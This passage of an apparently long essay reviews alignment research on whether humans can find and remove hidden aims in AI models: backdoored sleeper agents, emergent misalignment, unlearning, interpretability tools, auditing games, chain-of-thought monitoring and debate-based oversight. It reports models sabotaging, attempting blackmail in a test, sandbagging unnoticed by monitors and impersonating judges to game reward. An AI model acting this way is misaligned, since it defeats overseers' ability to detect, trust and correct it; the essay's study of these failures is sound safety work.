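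They also tried adversarial training, in which testers search for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and train the model not to respond to them that way. This taught a model to recognise its real signal more precisely. It behaved better on the testers' prompts but as badly as before when the signal appeared. This resembles what Yudkowsky and Soares fear would happen if people trained a system until an alarm stopped.

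Later work found some hidden behaviours easier to remove. Price and colleagues (2024), in *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, trained models to misbehave when shown news headlines from after their training ended, which is closer to how a real system might recognise that it was in use. Ordinary safety training removed this behaviour well, but it worked poorly when the trigger was something simpler, such as a fixed phrase. The difference was smaller in their larger models, and none of the models was large. In both studies the researchers trained the behaviour in deliberately, so neither shows how hard it would be to remove an aim a network had acquired by accident.

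Research on emergent misalignment provides better evidence about accidental bad conduct. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user about them. The examples contained nothing about people or politics, but the model afterwards gave malicious answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The effect didn't appear when the user in the training examples asked for the same insecure code for a computer security class. The first model seems to have learned something more like "I am the sort of assistant that harms people" than "write bad code".

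Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked inside such models and found a feature that was also active on text by morally dubious characters. Steering against it reduced the bad behaviour. Training on a few hundred harmless examples was also enough to restore good behaviour, without steering.

The retraining shows that people can change a bad thought without first finding it. Nobody needed to know which weights held the malicious character. The examples contained good answers, and the training procedure determined which weights to change, as it had when it made the model malicious. Of the four tasks, people still had to notice the problem and know what they wanted instead, but they did not have to locate the cause.

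It is less clear how much of the cause the retraining removed. The bilingual model had also learned to behave perfectly on the surface. If a few hundred good examples can reverse the effect of 6,000 bad ones, the most likely explanation is that both sets mostly switch the model between characters it had already learned from human writing, rather than creating or destroying one. A model retrained this way may be able to switch back with just as little training.

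A later paper by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), supports this caution. They let a model learn to cheat on programming tasks, and it went on to other kinds of misconduct, including sabotage. Standard safety training on chat conversations made it behave well in chat, but it continued to misbehave when it worked as an agent, carrying out longer tasks on a computer. More varied safety training helped. So did telling the model, while it was learning the programming tasks, that cheating was acceptable there, which gave it less reason to learn that it was a bad actor in general. Neither remedy required anyone to locate the misconduct in the weights, but someone had to test the model as an agent to notice that the first repair had failed.

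All of these models were openly malicious when asked the right question. Retraining can only act on behaviour that appears in training, and the sleeper agents show that behaviour which stays hidden can survive it.

### Planning for removal before training

Because a trained network mixes everything together, developers can try to keep some things separate from the start. The simplest way is to leave them out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text from which they had removed documents related to biological threats. They flagged documents using a list of suspicious terms, and in one version they then used a small classifier to identify which flagged documents were harmless. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as the training. The stricter filter removed more than 8% of documents,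 many of them presumably harmless, but O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

The filtered models knew little about the subject, and still knew little after training on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) meant to teach it to them. They resisted this retraining more than ten times better than models protected by methods applied after training. But they could still use the dangerous information if given it, for example through a search tool, and no defence in the study withstood retraining combined with a supply of documents. A superintelligence might also work out the missing information itself.

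Filtering depends on catching every relevant document, and people can't label trillions of words accurately. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a method that tolerates some labelling mistakes. Developers reserve part of the network for an unwanted subject, and during training, examples labelled as belonging to that subject can change only the weights in that part. What the network learns from unlabelled examples of the subject tends to collect there too, because the reserved part already handles the subject and so takes most of the adjustment. After training, the developers set those weights to zero.

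Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, used an improved version to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters that they had trained on English Wikipedia. They then measured how much biology text it took to make the model as good at the subject as one trained normally:

| How the model lost its biology | Tokens needed to restore it |
|---|---|
| RMU, after training | 13 million |
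| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
| Filtering out neighbouring subjects too | 92 million |
| Gradient routing, improved version | 92 million |

The drawback was that the model needed about 6% more computing power to learn everything else. In a separate test on even smaller models, less of the unwanted knowledge leaked out of the reserved part in the larger models than in the smaller ones.

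*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended this to several subjects at once, with a small removable module for each. One 800-million-parameter model had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, and developers could switch each on or off. In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, switching a module off had nearly the same effect as never training the model on that subject.

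A smaller experiment with children's stories shows what complete removal amounts to. A model that had never seen stories about deadlines still predicted them as well as an ordinary model does 65% of the way through its training. A model with a module switched off predicted them as well as an ordinary model does 61% of the way through. Much of what it takes to follow one children's story helps with any other, so a skill doesn't disappear entirely while related skills remain.

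These methods can't be used on a network that has already been trained, but there are two ways round that. One is distillation, which Lee and colleagues tested by taking a model after unlearning and training a new network, starting from random weights, to imitate its outputs. The new network learned the wanted behaviour but not the hidden ability. In some cases it was nearly as slow to relearn the unwanted skill as a network trained on filtered data. The original model's outputs after unlearning contain no Korean, so a network trained only on them has no examples from which to learn it.

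Training a new network from scratch takes a lot of compute, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old one and repairing it. If θ stands for the treated model's weights and N for random numbers, the damaged weights are (1 − α)θ + αβN, where β sets the amount of noise. Setting α to 0 leaves the weights unchanged, while setting both α and β to 1 replaces them entirely with noise. Intermediate values destroy part of what is hidden in the network but leave enough intact for it to recover its useful abilities quickly. At its strongest setting, the method was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data, used 60% to 80% as much compute, and needed labels for only 0.01% of the data.

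The other way is to move the unwanted knowledge after training. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) work with models whose layers consist of many small sub-networks, called experts, of which only a few handle any given word. They add new experts, train the model so that hazardous material uses and changes only these, and then remove them. In Qwen3.5, this cut accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology by 48.4 percentage points, while accuracy on a general knowledge test changed by less than 3 points. Some hazardous knowledge stays in the rest of the network, and they remove it by lightly applying RMU.

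The durability test is especially relevant to misalignment because it involved no attacker. Jin and colleagues gave the models 250 million tokens of further training, of the sort that developers routinely do. A model treated with RMU alone rose from 44.1% to 78.3% on the hazardous questions, close to the untreated original's 83.2%. Their own model rose from 32.4% to 42.8%, where guessing would score 25%. They put the removable experts back for the further training and took them out again afterwards, so their result is better evidence of what a careful developer can achieve than of what an outsider with the stripped model could recover.

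### Whether the obstacle is intelligence

Step 2 is false as a general statement. People can find directions in a network that represent a trait and turn them down, overwrite a fact, retrain a model out of broadly malicious behaviour, and remove knowledge of a subject with a loss of a few points elsewhere. But they can't remove exactly one thing and know that it is gone, as a programmer can with a line of code. Methods applied after training usually hide more of a behaviour than they remove, and the cleaner methods need someone to decide what to remove before or during extra training.

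Much of the difficulty comes from how networks store things. In the triangle, the first stored number carries all of A and part of B and C, so setting it to zero removes A but also leaves B and C at 0.75. A superintelligence with only that tool would get the same result. It might do better by adjusting other weights to compensate, but so might a person with a computer, since ordinary training already makes billions of such adjustments without anyone having to understand them.

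Progress since 2024 supports the same conclusion. After a subject was removed with a newer method, restoring it took 92 million tokens of text, compared with 13 million for older methods. The researchers behind the newer method were no more intelligent than their predecessors. They changed how the network learned, so that the subject was stored separately and could be removed. If the obstacle had been that humans aren't clever enough to read the weights, changing how the network stored the subject would not have helped so much.

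That reasoning has a limit, because each of the cleaner methods starts with examples. Developers can collect articles on virology and send them to a module. They have no labelled collection of documents that would make a model want to deceive them, and a model could form such an aim from documents that are individually harmless, as GPT-4o formed a malicious character from code. Gradient routing has been shown to isolate subjects and languages, but not aims, and the largest model in those experiments had 5 billion parameters. People would have to find an aim that nobody put there and that never shows in behaviour before they could remove it. More intelligence could well help with that search, and so could better instruments.

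## Experiments on reading what a network is thinking

People have to look inside the network to find an aim that never shows in behaviour. A large model computes thousands of activations for every word at every layer, so they need tools to examine it. The existing tools differ mostly in how much users have to know before they start looking.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe tests activations for one property that a researcher has chosen in advance. Suppose she wants to know when a network is processing text about music and, for simplicity, looks at only two activations. They average (3, 1) over sentences about music and (1, 1) over other sentences, so the difference is (2, 0). To score a new sentence, she multiplies its first activation by 2 and its second by 0, then adds the results. The two averages score 6 and 2, so she counts anything above the midpoint, 4, as music. A sentence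 with activations (2.6, 5) scores 5.2, so she counts it as music. A real probe does the same with thousands of activations.

In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and other Anthropic researchers tried this on the models that behaved well until a signal appeared in the prompt. They took a question, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, answered it once with yes and once with no, and built a probe from the model's activations, without needing any examples of the bad behaviour. More than 99% of the time, a prompt that triggered the bad behaviour scored higher on the probe than one that didn't.

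A person can therefore catch a model without being able to follow its thinking. But the researchers had to know what to ask, and they cautioned that planted behaviour may be unusually easy to detect. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) add in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that a probe may pick up information that a network holds but doesn't use.

A sparse autoencoder doesn't require anyone to choose the property in advance. It is a second network that learns to approximate the first network's activations as a weighted sum of a few features from a very long list. Its training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λΣfᵢ, where x is the original activations, x̂ is the rebuilt ones and fᵢ is the strength of each feature. The second term penalises using many features at once, and λ sets how heavily. In the triangle of three features stored in two numbers, a good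 autoencoder would identify B and C as both present from (−1, 0).

The features come without names. To name one, a person has to look at the passages that activate it most strongly and guess what they have in common. If the person can't recognise anything the passages share, the feature stays unnamed.

### Circuit tracing

Researchers use circuit tracing to look for the steps that lead from a question to a model's answer. They replace parts of the model with a more readable stand-in built from features, run one prompt, and calculate how much each feature contributed to each later one. The result is a diagram called an attribution graph.

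Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) published many of these in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. When they asked a Claude model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph ran from Dallas to Texas to Austin, although the model never wrote "Texas". When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the answer changed to Sacramento. In another case, the model added 36 and 59 by estimating the sum along one path and working out its last digit along another. When they asked how it had done this, the model described carrying the 1, as taught in school, so its explanation of the calculation was less accurate than the graph.

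The method is laborious, and Lindsey and colleagues said it gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Each graph also covers a single prompt, so researchers can use it to explain a suspicious answer only after somebody has noticed the answer.

### Descriptions in words

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says such tools "don't speak for themselves", because their output is still complicated. Several groups have therefore trained language models to describe activations in ordinary English.

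An activation oracle is a copy of a model, further trained to take the original's activations as input and answer questions about them. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained theirs on about a million examples, which took only 90 hours of processor time for a model with 70 billion parameters. An auditor can ask an oracle any question. For instance, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses an oracle to ask whether a model believes it is in a test or in real use. The question is asked with the two options in each order, because the oracle may favour whichever comes last.

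The answers are hard to trust. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) explains that an oracle can reconstruct the text the model was reading and answer from that. If the text were a threatening letter, the answer "threat" might reveal nothing about how the model interpreted it. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites tests in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check, and reports that an oracle's stated confidence is almost useless for predicting whether it is right. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes blind spots, where an oracle may fail to express a particular concept even though the activations contain it.

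In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic included a check in their method for describing activations. One language model turns an activation into a description, and another, which sees only the description, tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards both models when the rebuilt activation closely matches the original. A person can measure the match without understanding the activation, and an unrelated description would score badly. But the reward doesn't require a description to be true. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* does not call even an implausible description false. If a description mentions dogs when the text is a recipe, it is probably wrong about the underlying computation, but nobody can rule out that the network was using something to do with dogs.

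### A model with a hidden aim

In an auditing game, one group plants an aim in a model and another has to discover it, which shows what people can find with such tools. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on documents about supposed flaws in reward models, the AIs that score a language model's answers during training. According to the documents, reward models favoured recipes with chocolate and answers that recommended bottled water, among many other things. The model learned to exploit these flaws and to hide that it was doing so.

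Four teams investigated without knowing any of this. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth could only send the model messages and did not find it.

The successful teams used three kinds of evidence. Sparse autoencoders revealed features connected with reward models and their biases. Searches of the training data found the documents describing those biases. The teams also got the model to reveal what it was hiding, for example by having it write the *user's* next message, since it had learned to hide this information only when writing as the assistant.

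The game is evidence against the claim that humans can't locate an unwanted aim in a trained network. It is weaker evidence about step 4, because the teams were experts and the model was far from superintelligent. The teams also had help that auditors of a real system might lack, because the training data included documents that described the aim. An aim that arose by accident would have no such documents.

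### Automated auditors

Humans can't play the same game twice, so researchers have had AI agents play it instead. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Anthropic, 2025), an agent with chat, data-search and interpretability tools found the same hidden aim in 13% of its attempts. It tended to stick with its first idea. When Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Another agent, which held hundreds of probing conversations at once, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person then had to read the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

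Anthropic released a public tool of this second sort, Petri, in October 2025. A researcher writes a short instruction about what to look for. An auditor AI then plays the user and simulates the tested model's surroundings, a judge AI scores the conversation, and people review the worst cases. *Petri* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a first trial in which 111 instructions brought out deception and attempts to subvert oversight across 14 leading models. The trial does not give a detection rate, because nobody knows how much misbehaviour Petri missed. Anthropic has used the tool on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. *Petri 2.0* (Anthropic, 2026) made the scenarios more realistic so that models would be less likely to recognise them as tests.

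Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, measured detection on 56 models. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to Russia's interests, in four ways each, and trained the models not to confess. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5. It made ten guesses per attempt and succeeded if any of them was right, so the rates are generous:

| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Attempts that succeeded |
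|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Summaries of Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| A tool that steers the model towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, written by a helper AI | 58.0% |

Petri's figure is low partly because its standard instructions concentrate on dramatic sabotage. It helped the investigator find models that defer to users who are wrong (41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17 without it). But investigators who had read the summaries questioned the model only about a third as often, and missed behaviours they would otherwise have found.

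Tools that read or alter activations did worse than the best prompting tools. They raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the milder training against confessing, but lowered it when that training was stronger. On the most resistant models, which had learned from example conversations, the success rate averaged 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than about two percentage points. A misaligned superintelligence would presumably conceal its aims at least as well as these models did.

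Some of the failures came from poor reasoning by the investigator. One model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The autoencoder found features related to the format of programming-contest problems, a good clue, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis against evidence is easy and coming up with the right one is hard. That is a reason to want cleverer auditors, but it doesn't show that they must be as capable as the model. This benchmark couldn't show that, because its investigator was newer than the Llama 3.3 model it examined and probably more capable.

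Auditing works better on a model that isn't hiding anything. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic openly. A person working with an auditing agent caught all three and did not accuse either of two harmless ones.

### Words a model is ready to say

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues reported that Claude models do much of their deliberate reasoning in a small part of their activations that people can read as words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, starts from a question about cause and effect: if one nudged the activations at some layer slightly, how would the model's choice of words change, now or later in the text? They calculated this for many positions in a thousand texts and averaged the results:

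J = average of ∂h(final)/∂h(layer)

Here h stands for the activations at a given layer, and J is a table of how each number at that layer affects each number at the final layer. J and the model's own rule for turning final activations into words together give each word in the model's vocabulary a direction. An activation that lies strongly along the "spider" direction makes the model more likely to say "spider", though it may never do so. The J-space is the set of activations that can be made by adding together a few of these directions, usually no more than 25.

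They tested this by swapping directions. Before completing "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model had "spider" in its J-space. When they replaced it with "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions that need an unspoken intermediate step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. When Opus 4.5 was given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate results 21 and 42 and then the answer, 49, ranked first in successive layers.

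Most of what a model computes lies outside the J-space, which accounts for at most 10% of the variation in activations across inputs at any layer. Typically only 6% or 7% of the model's representation of a single concept lies inside it. Yet that small part influences what the model reports more than the rest does. In one test, the model thought of an item, such as a sport, and then named it. Swapping the part of the representation inside the J-space brought the new item into the model's top five answers 59% of the time, while swapping the much larger remainder did so 5% of the time.

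The rest supports more routine processing. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and changed "Spanish" to "French" in its J-space. The model then answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

Researchers also used the lens to look for hidden aims. When a test gave Sonnet 4.5 the chance to blackmail an executive, the lens showed "leverage" before the model had written anything. It also showed "fake" and "fictional". Suppressing the words that marked the scene as a test raised the number of blackmail attempts from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. In the model with the hidden aim from the auditing game, "reward" and "bias" appeared even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?", but neither appeared in a comparison model.

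That last result is less impressive than it sounds, because Gurnee and colleagues knew the aim and searched for those two words. An auditor who didn't know the aim would have seen them in a list with "ai", "chat" and "bot", and had to guess what they meant. The lens shows "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how they are related, and sometimes it shows words that make no sense. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that watching the J-space is enough for safety. Misbehaviour that had become routine through practice might bypass the J-space, as the Spanish did.

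### The written chain of thought

The easiest way to see what a model is thinking is to read its chain of thought, the working that many models write out before they answer. People can read it, and so can another AI that checks for signs of misbehaviour. There is some evidence that models use this writing to work out their answers. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the J-space, the model's answers to school mathematics problems suffered much less if it could write out its steps, presumably because it no longer had to keep track of them internally.

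But a model may leave out things that matter, and what it writes may be inaccurate. Yudkowsky and Soares say these traces are misleading and leave an AI ample room to hide thoughts. In 2025, several OpenAI researchers signed a paper that called the chain of thought valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*.

Chain-of-thought monitoring has since become less reliable. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI found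 no sign that Astra was hiding reasoning in innocent-looking text.

OpenAI responds that training the model to be aligned is the main protection and monitoring is an additional one. It also isolates its models more strictly than before. It stresses that the evasion occurred mostly in tests whose prompts requested it, and that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. It also says the findings underline the need for auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

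Using more than one layer of safety is sensible, but alignment training and monitoring aren't independent. People judge whether the training worked partly by watching the model, and a model that reveals less will draw fewer flags even if it behaves no better. If the flags in the simulation relied on the chain of thought, some of the improvement could come from Astra revealing less. Astra may well be better aligned than Sol, but it is also more capable, and the evidence for its alignment is weaker.

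### Thoughts people have no word for

One can interpret these experiments as showing that tools let people read minds more capable than their own. Few people could tell what a protein does from the sequence of letters that represents it. Gurnee and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 had worked this out, and to read the answer through the lens they needed only to recognise a word.

Another reading is that the tools work only for thoughts people already have concepts for. The Jacobian lens has directions only for the items in the model's vocabulary. A probe requires examples of the concept, and someone has to name an autoencoder's features. Yudkowsky and Soares say that people are already bad at reading AIs' thoughts, and they expect this to get harder as AIs get smarter and their thoughts become less comprehensible.

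AlphaZero, which plays chess far better than any human, provides a rare test with a superhuman system. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues extracted concepts from its activations and kept those that seemed new and that another AI could learn from examples. They showed four top grandmasters positions illustrating these concepts, and the grandmasters afterwards chose AlphaZero's moves more often in similar positions. So people can sometimes learn a concept they lacked. But the study left out any concept that the other AI couldn't learn from examples, and the result may not hold for people less skilled than these grandmasters.

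The second reading seems closer to the truth about present tools, but it supports the equal-aligner thesis less than one might expect. People might be able to notice misalignment by catching a superintelligence thinking about deceiving them, a concept they understand, without having to follow its whole plan. But they could miss a plan that harms them without involving any such concept, or one that has become too routine to show up where they apply the tools.

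AI systems now write many of the explanations. They name features and describe activations, and in Petri they act as both auditor and judge. This brings back step 5, because somebody has to check their work, and an oracle copied from the model it describes may share that model's errors. Humans can often check an explanation by experiment. If an AI claims that a certain direction means "spider", replacing it with "ant" should change the model's answer about the number of legs from eight to six, which anyone can verify. The claim that a model has *no* hidden aim is harder to test this way because it doesn't predict such a specific result.

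## Experiments in which weaker overseers judge or train stronger models

An overseer who can't interpret a network's activations can still judge its answers. Much of a language model's training already consists of people or other AIs scoring what it writes. No superintelligence exists to test this method on, so researchers use a more capable model to stand in for the superintelligence, and non-experts or weak language models to stand in for humanity. They mostly choose questions whose answers they know, so they can measure how often the overseer is wrong.

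### People with an unreliable assistant

The researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed one such design in 2021. It is called "sandwiching" because the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and that of experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who only judge at the end whether the non-experts succeeded. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a language model that has absorbed more medical research than any doctor, along with a great deal of debunked research and uninformed opinion. The test is whether people with no medical training can get it to give only sound advice without consulting a doctor or a textbook.

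In their own, simpler experiment, people answered multiple-choice questions with the help of a chatbot that often made mistakes. Some questions came from exams in specialised subjects, and others were about stories of around 5,000 words, which the participants had five minutes to read. With the chatbot's help, people scored about 10 percentage points higher than the chatbot did alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. Only ten people took part, and the results exclude two who had outperformed the chatbot without help.

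Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed these data and found a less encouraging explanation. On the exam questions, people who had more than one exchange with the chatbot were less likely to be right. Much of the gain may therefore have come from people answering the questions they knew and accepting the chatbot's answers to the rest. If the person and the chatbot know different things, they can do better together this way than either could alone, even if the person never notices a chatbot mistake. The benefit disappears once the chatbot knows everything the person does, as a superintelligence presumably would.

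Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment in which that strategy would seldom work. They asked 192 people questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language, and told them that the chatbot was right most of the time but not always. Participants were right 55% of the time on their own, compared with 50% for guessing, and 71% of the time after questioning the chatbot. The chatbot was right 75% of the time, so always agreeing with it would have worked better.

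Each of the 192 participants had one question that the chatbot had got wrong when the researchers asked it directly. Participants answered 72 of these questions correctly. In 20 of the 72, the chatbot happened to support the right answer during the conversation, and 12 others came from slips, prior knowledge or luck. In the remaining 40, about a fifth of the 192, participants drew contradictions out of the chatbot or worked out the answer from what it told them. Participants' scores on four tests of numeracy and reasoning predicted success weakly or not at all, so at least within this group, cleverer people were not much better at overseeing the chatbot.

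In a second study, people could check a chatbot's answers by searching online, and they became more confident in the answers afterwards, even when the answers were wrong. Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, would explain this. In the first study, people who read arguments for both possible answers before they began were no more accurate overall, but they did better on the questions the chatbot had got wrong.

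### Debates before a weaker judge

In a debate, the judge reads arguments for both sides. In theory, this lets a weak judge settle very hard questions, as long as lies are harder to defend than to refute. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine sets of questions in subjects such as mathematics, logic and reading comprehension. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were that same model and three weaker ones.

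Judges were more accurate after a debate than after consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge may question it. But consultancy is a weak baseline, because the researchers assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. A judge answering alone is a tougher comparison. When only the debaters could read the text that a question was about, debate helped every judge except the weakest. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, the two middling judges gained little or nothing from debate, and the weakest did better alone. The strongest judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, was the most accurate overall, but it also did better alone, even though the debaters were copies of it and therefore no more capable.

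In a more realistic version, the AI argued for the answer it would have given anyway. When the judge heard only this AI, it tended to accept the answer whether it was right or wrong. In a debate, the judge was much better at rejecting wrong answers, though it also rejected more right ones.

A newer paper, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), explains some of these mixed results. In its experiments, one AI proposed a solution, a second copy of it agreed or disagreed and gave reasons, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. The tasks were programming problems and abstract logic puzzles, which a computer can mark. The table shows how many problems each model could solve alone, and how much the judge's score changed when it heard from both copies instead of only the proposer. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognising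 right and wrong solutions.

| Stronger model and judge | Stronger model solves | Judge solves | Change in judge's score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash (logic) | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 (logic) | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B (programming) | 73.7% | 65.2% | +7.3 to +14.0, depending on the prompt |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B (programming) | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 (not significant) |
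| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B (programming) | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) |

The capability gap doesn't explain which judges benefited from a critic. The gap is about nine percentage points in both the third and fourth rows, yet the critic helped only one of the two judges. Gemini 3 Flash, the judge with by far the widest gap, was among those that gained most. According to Elasky and colleagues, a critic helped only if it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections for itself. When gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict, it had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. It deferred to the critic, much as Recchia's participants deferred to their chatbot.

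This explanation is still a hypothesis because the evidence covers only five pairs of models. If it is right, the judge can be far weaker than the critic, provided it can test a specific objection, such as an input on which a program gives the wrong output. Later rounds of argument added almost nothing to the critic's first statement. An overseer most needs to avoid approving wrong solutions, and where the critic helped, judges also approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of them.

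The main experiments in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used human judges who were not experts. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. The judges picked the true statement out of two 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% of the time afterwards. Among people who instead questioned a single consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is not a significant change.

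About half of the improvement in the judges' accuracy after debates would also have occurred if they had set aside their beliefs and tossed a coin. The rest put them less than eight percentage points above chance. Combining several people's verdicts, with more weight for the confident ones, raised accuracy to only 65.3%.

Carro and colleagues found that debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (not quite a significant change), and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The two larger models already knew most of the answers and had little room to improve. Gemma's fall is harder to explain. Gemma and the human participants were among the judges furthest below the debaters in ability, yet debate made the humans more accurate and Gemma less so. Results from a weak AI judge may therefore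 be a poor guide to how similarly weak human judges would do.

### Training a stronger model with a weaker teacher

Training a model is harder for an overseer than judging a single answer. Training rewards the model many thousands of times for whatever the overseer approves of, so a model that can exploit the overseer's mistakes has many chances to learn how.

Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced a basic experiment of this kind in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained a strong model on answers from a weaker one, mistakes included, and found that the student could outperform its teacher. They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

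(student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the score the strong model reaches when it trains on correct answers. Suppose the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 90%, and the student scores 78%. The student has recovered 18 of the 30 points between teacher and ceiling, or 60%. A figure of 0% means the student is no better than its teacher, and 100% means the teacher's mistakes did no harm. Researchers have since given AI agents that do alignment research the goal of raising this figure.

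A stronger student can outperform its weaker teacher because it may already have most of the ability it needs, so the teacher's answers mainly show it which task to do. The student can't easily learn the teacher's mistakes if they are scattered, but it can learn a kind of mistake that the teacher makes repeatedly. People judging a superintelligence would probably repeat the same kinds of mistakes, because they share many biases.

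In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as its judge. The judge stayed fixed during training and could solve 66.7% of the test problems itself. The trained model started slightly below that score and soon passed it.

When the judge alone decided the reward, the model's accuracy rose to 72.6% and then declined, while the judge's approval kept rising. The model had learned to win approval without solving the problem, and by 30% of the way through training, around 90% of its solutions contained comments impersonating the judge or a critic. In a second version of the experiment, the same model also learned to criticise solutions, and the judge read the criticism before deciding. Accuracy then reached 74.7% and stayed there for much longer. Training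 on the correct answers gave 77.3% accuracy.

Kenton and colleagues report that debate recovered 45% of the gap, measured from the best accuracy reached with the judge alone: (74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63). Measured from the judge's own ability, as in Burns's definition, training recovered about 56% of the gap without the critic and 76% with it. The critic's more important contribution may be sustaining accuracy, because developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

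They also weakened the judge by not letting it reason before answering and by limiting its answer to fewer than fifty words. The model learned to exploit the weakened judge sooner. Letting the model reply to the criticism brought its accuracy nearly back to the level it had reached with the normal judge and one round of criticism. A better procedure could make up for much of the judge's lost ability.

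The researchers also had to stop the critic from exploiting the judge. In early trials with no word limit, the critic wrote more and more and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards long answers. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, but they also prevent a critic from fully explaining a subtle error. The researchers think models will learn to exploit the judge by default unless developers restrict them in a similar way.

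The researchers also tested a crude kind of misalignment by instructing the model to give wrong answers. The model learned during training to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, because a correct solution was the easier way to win. The researchers call this a mild test, since an instruction in a prompt is far easier to override than an aim the model has already learned.

### Elo scores for overseers

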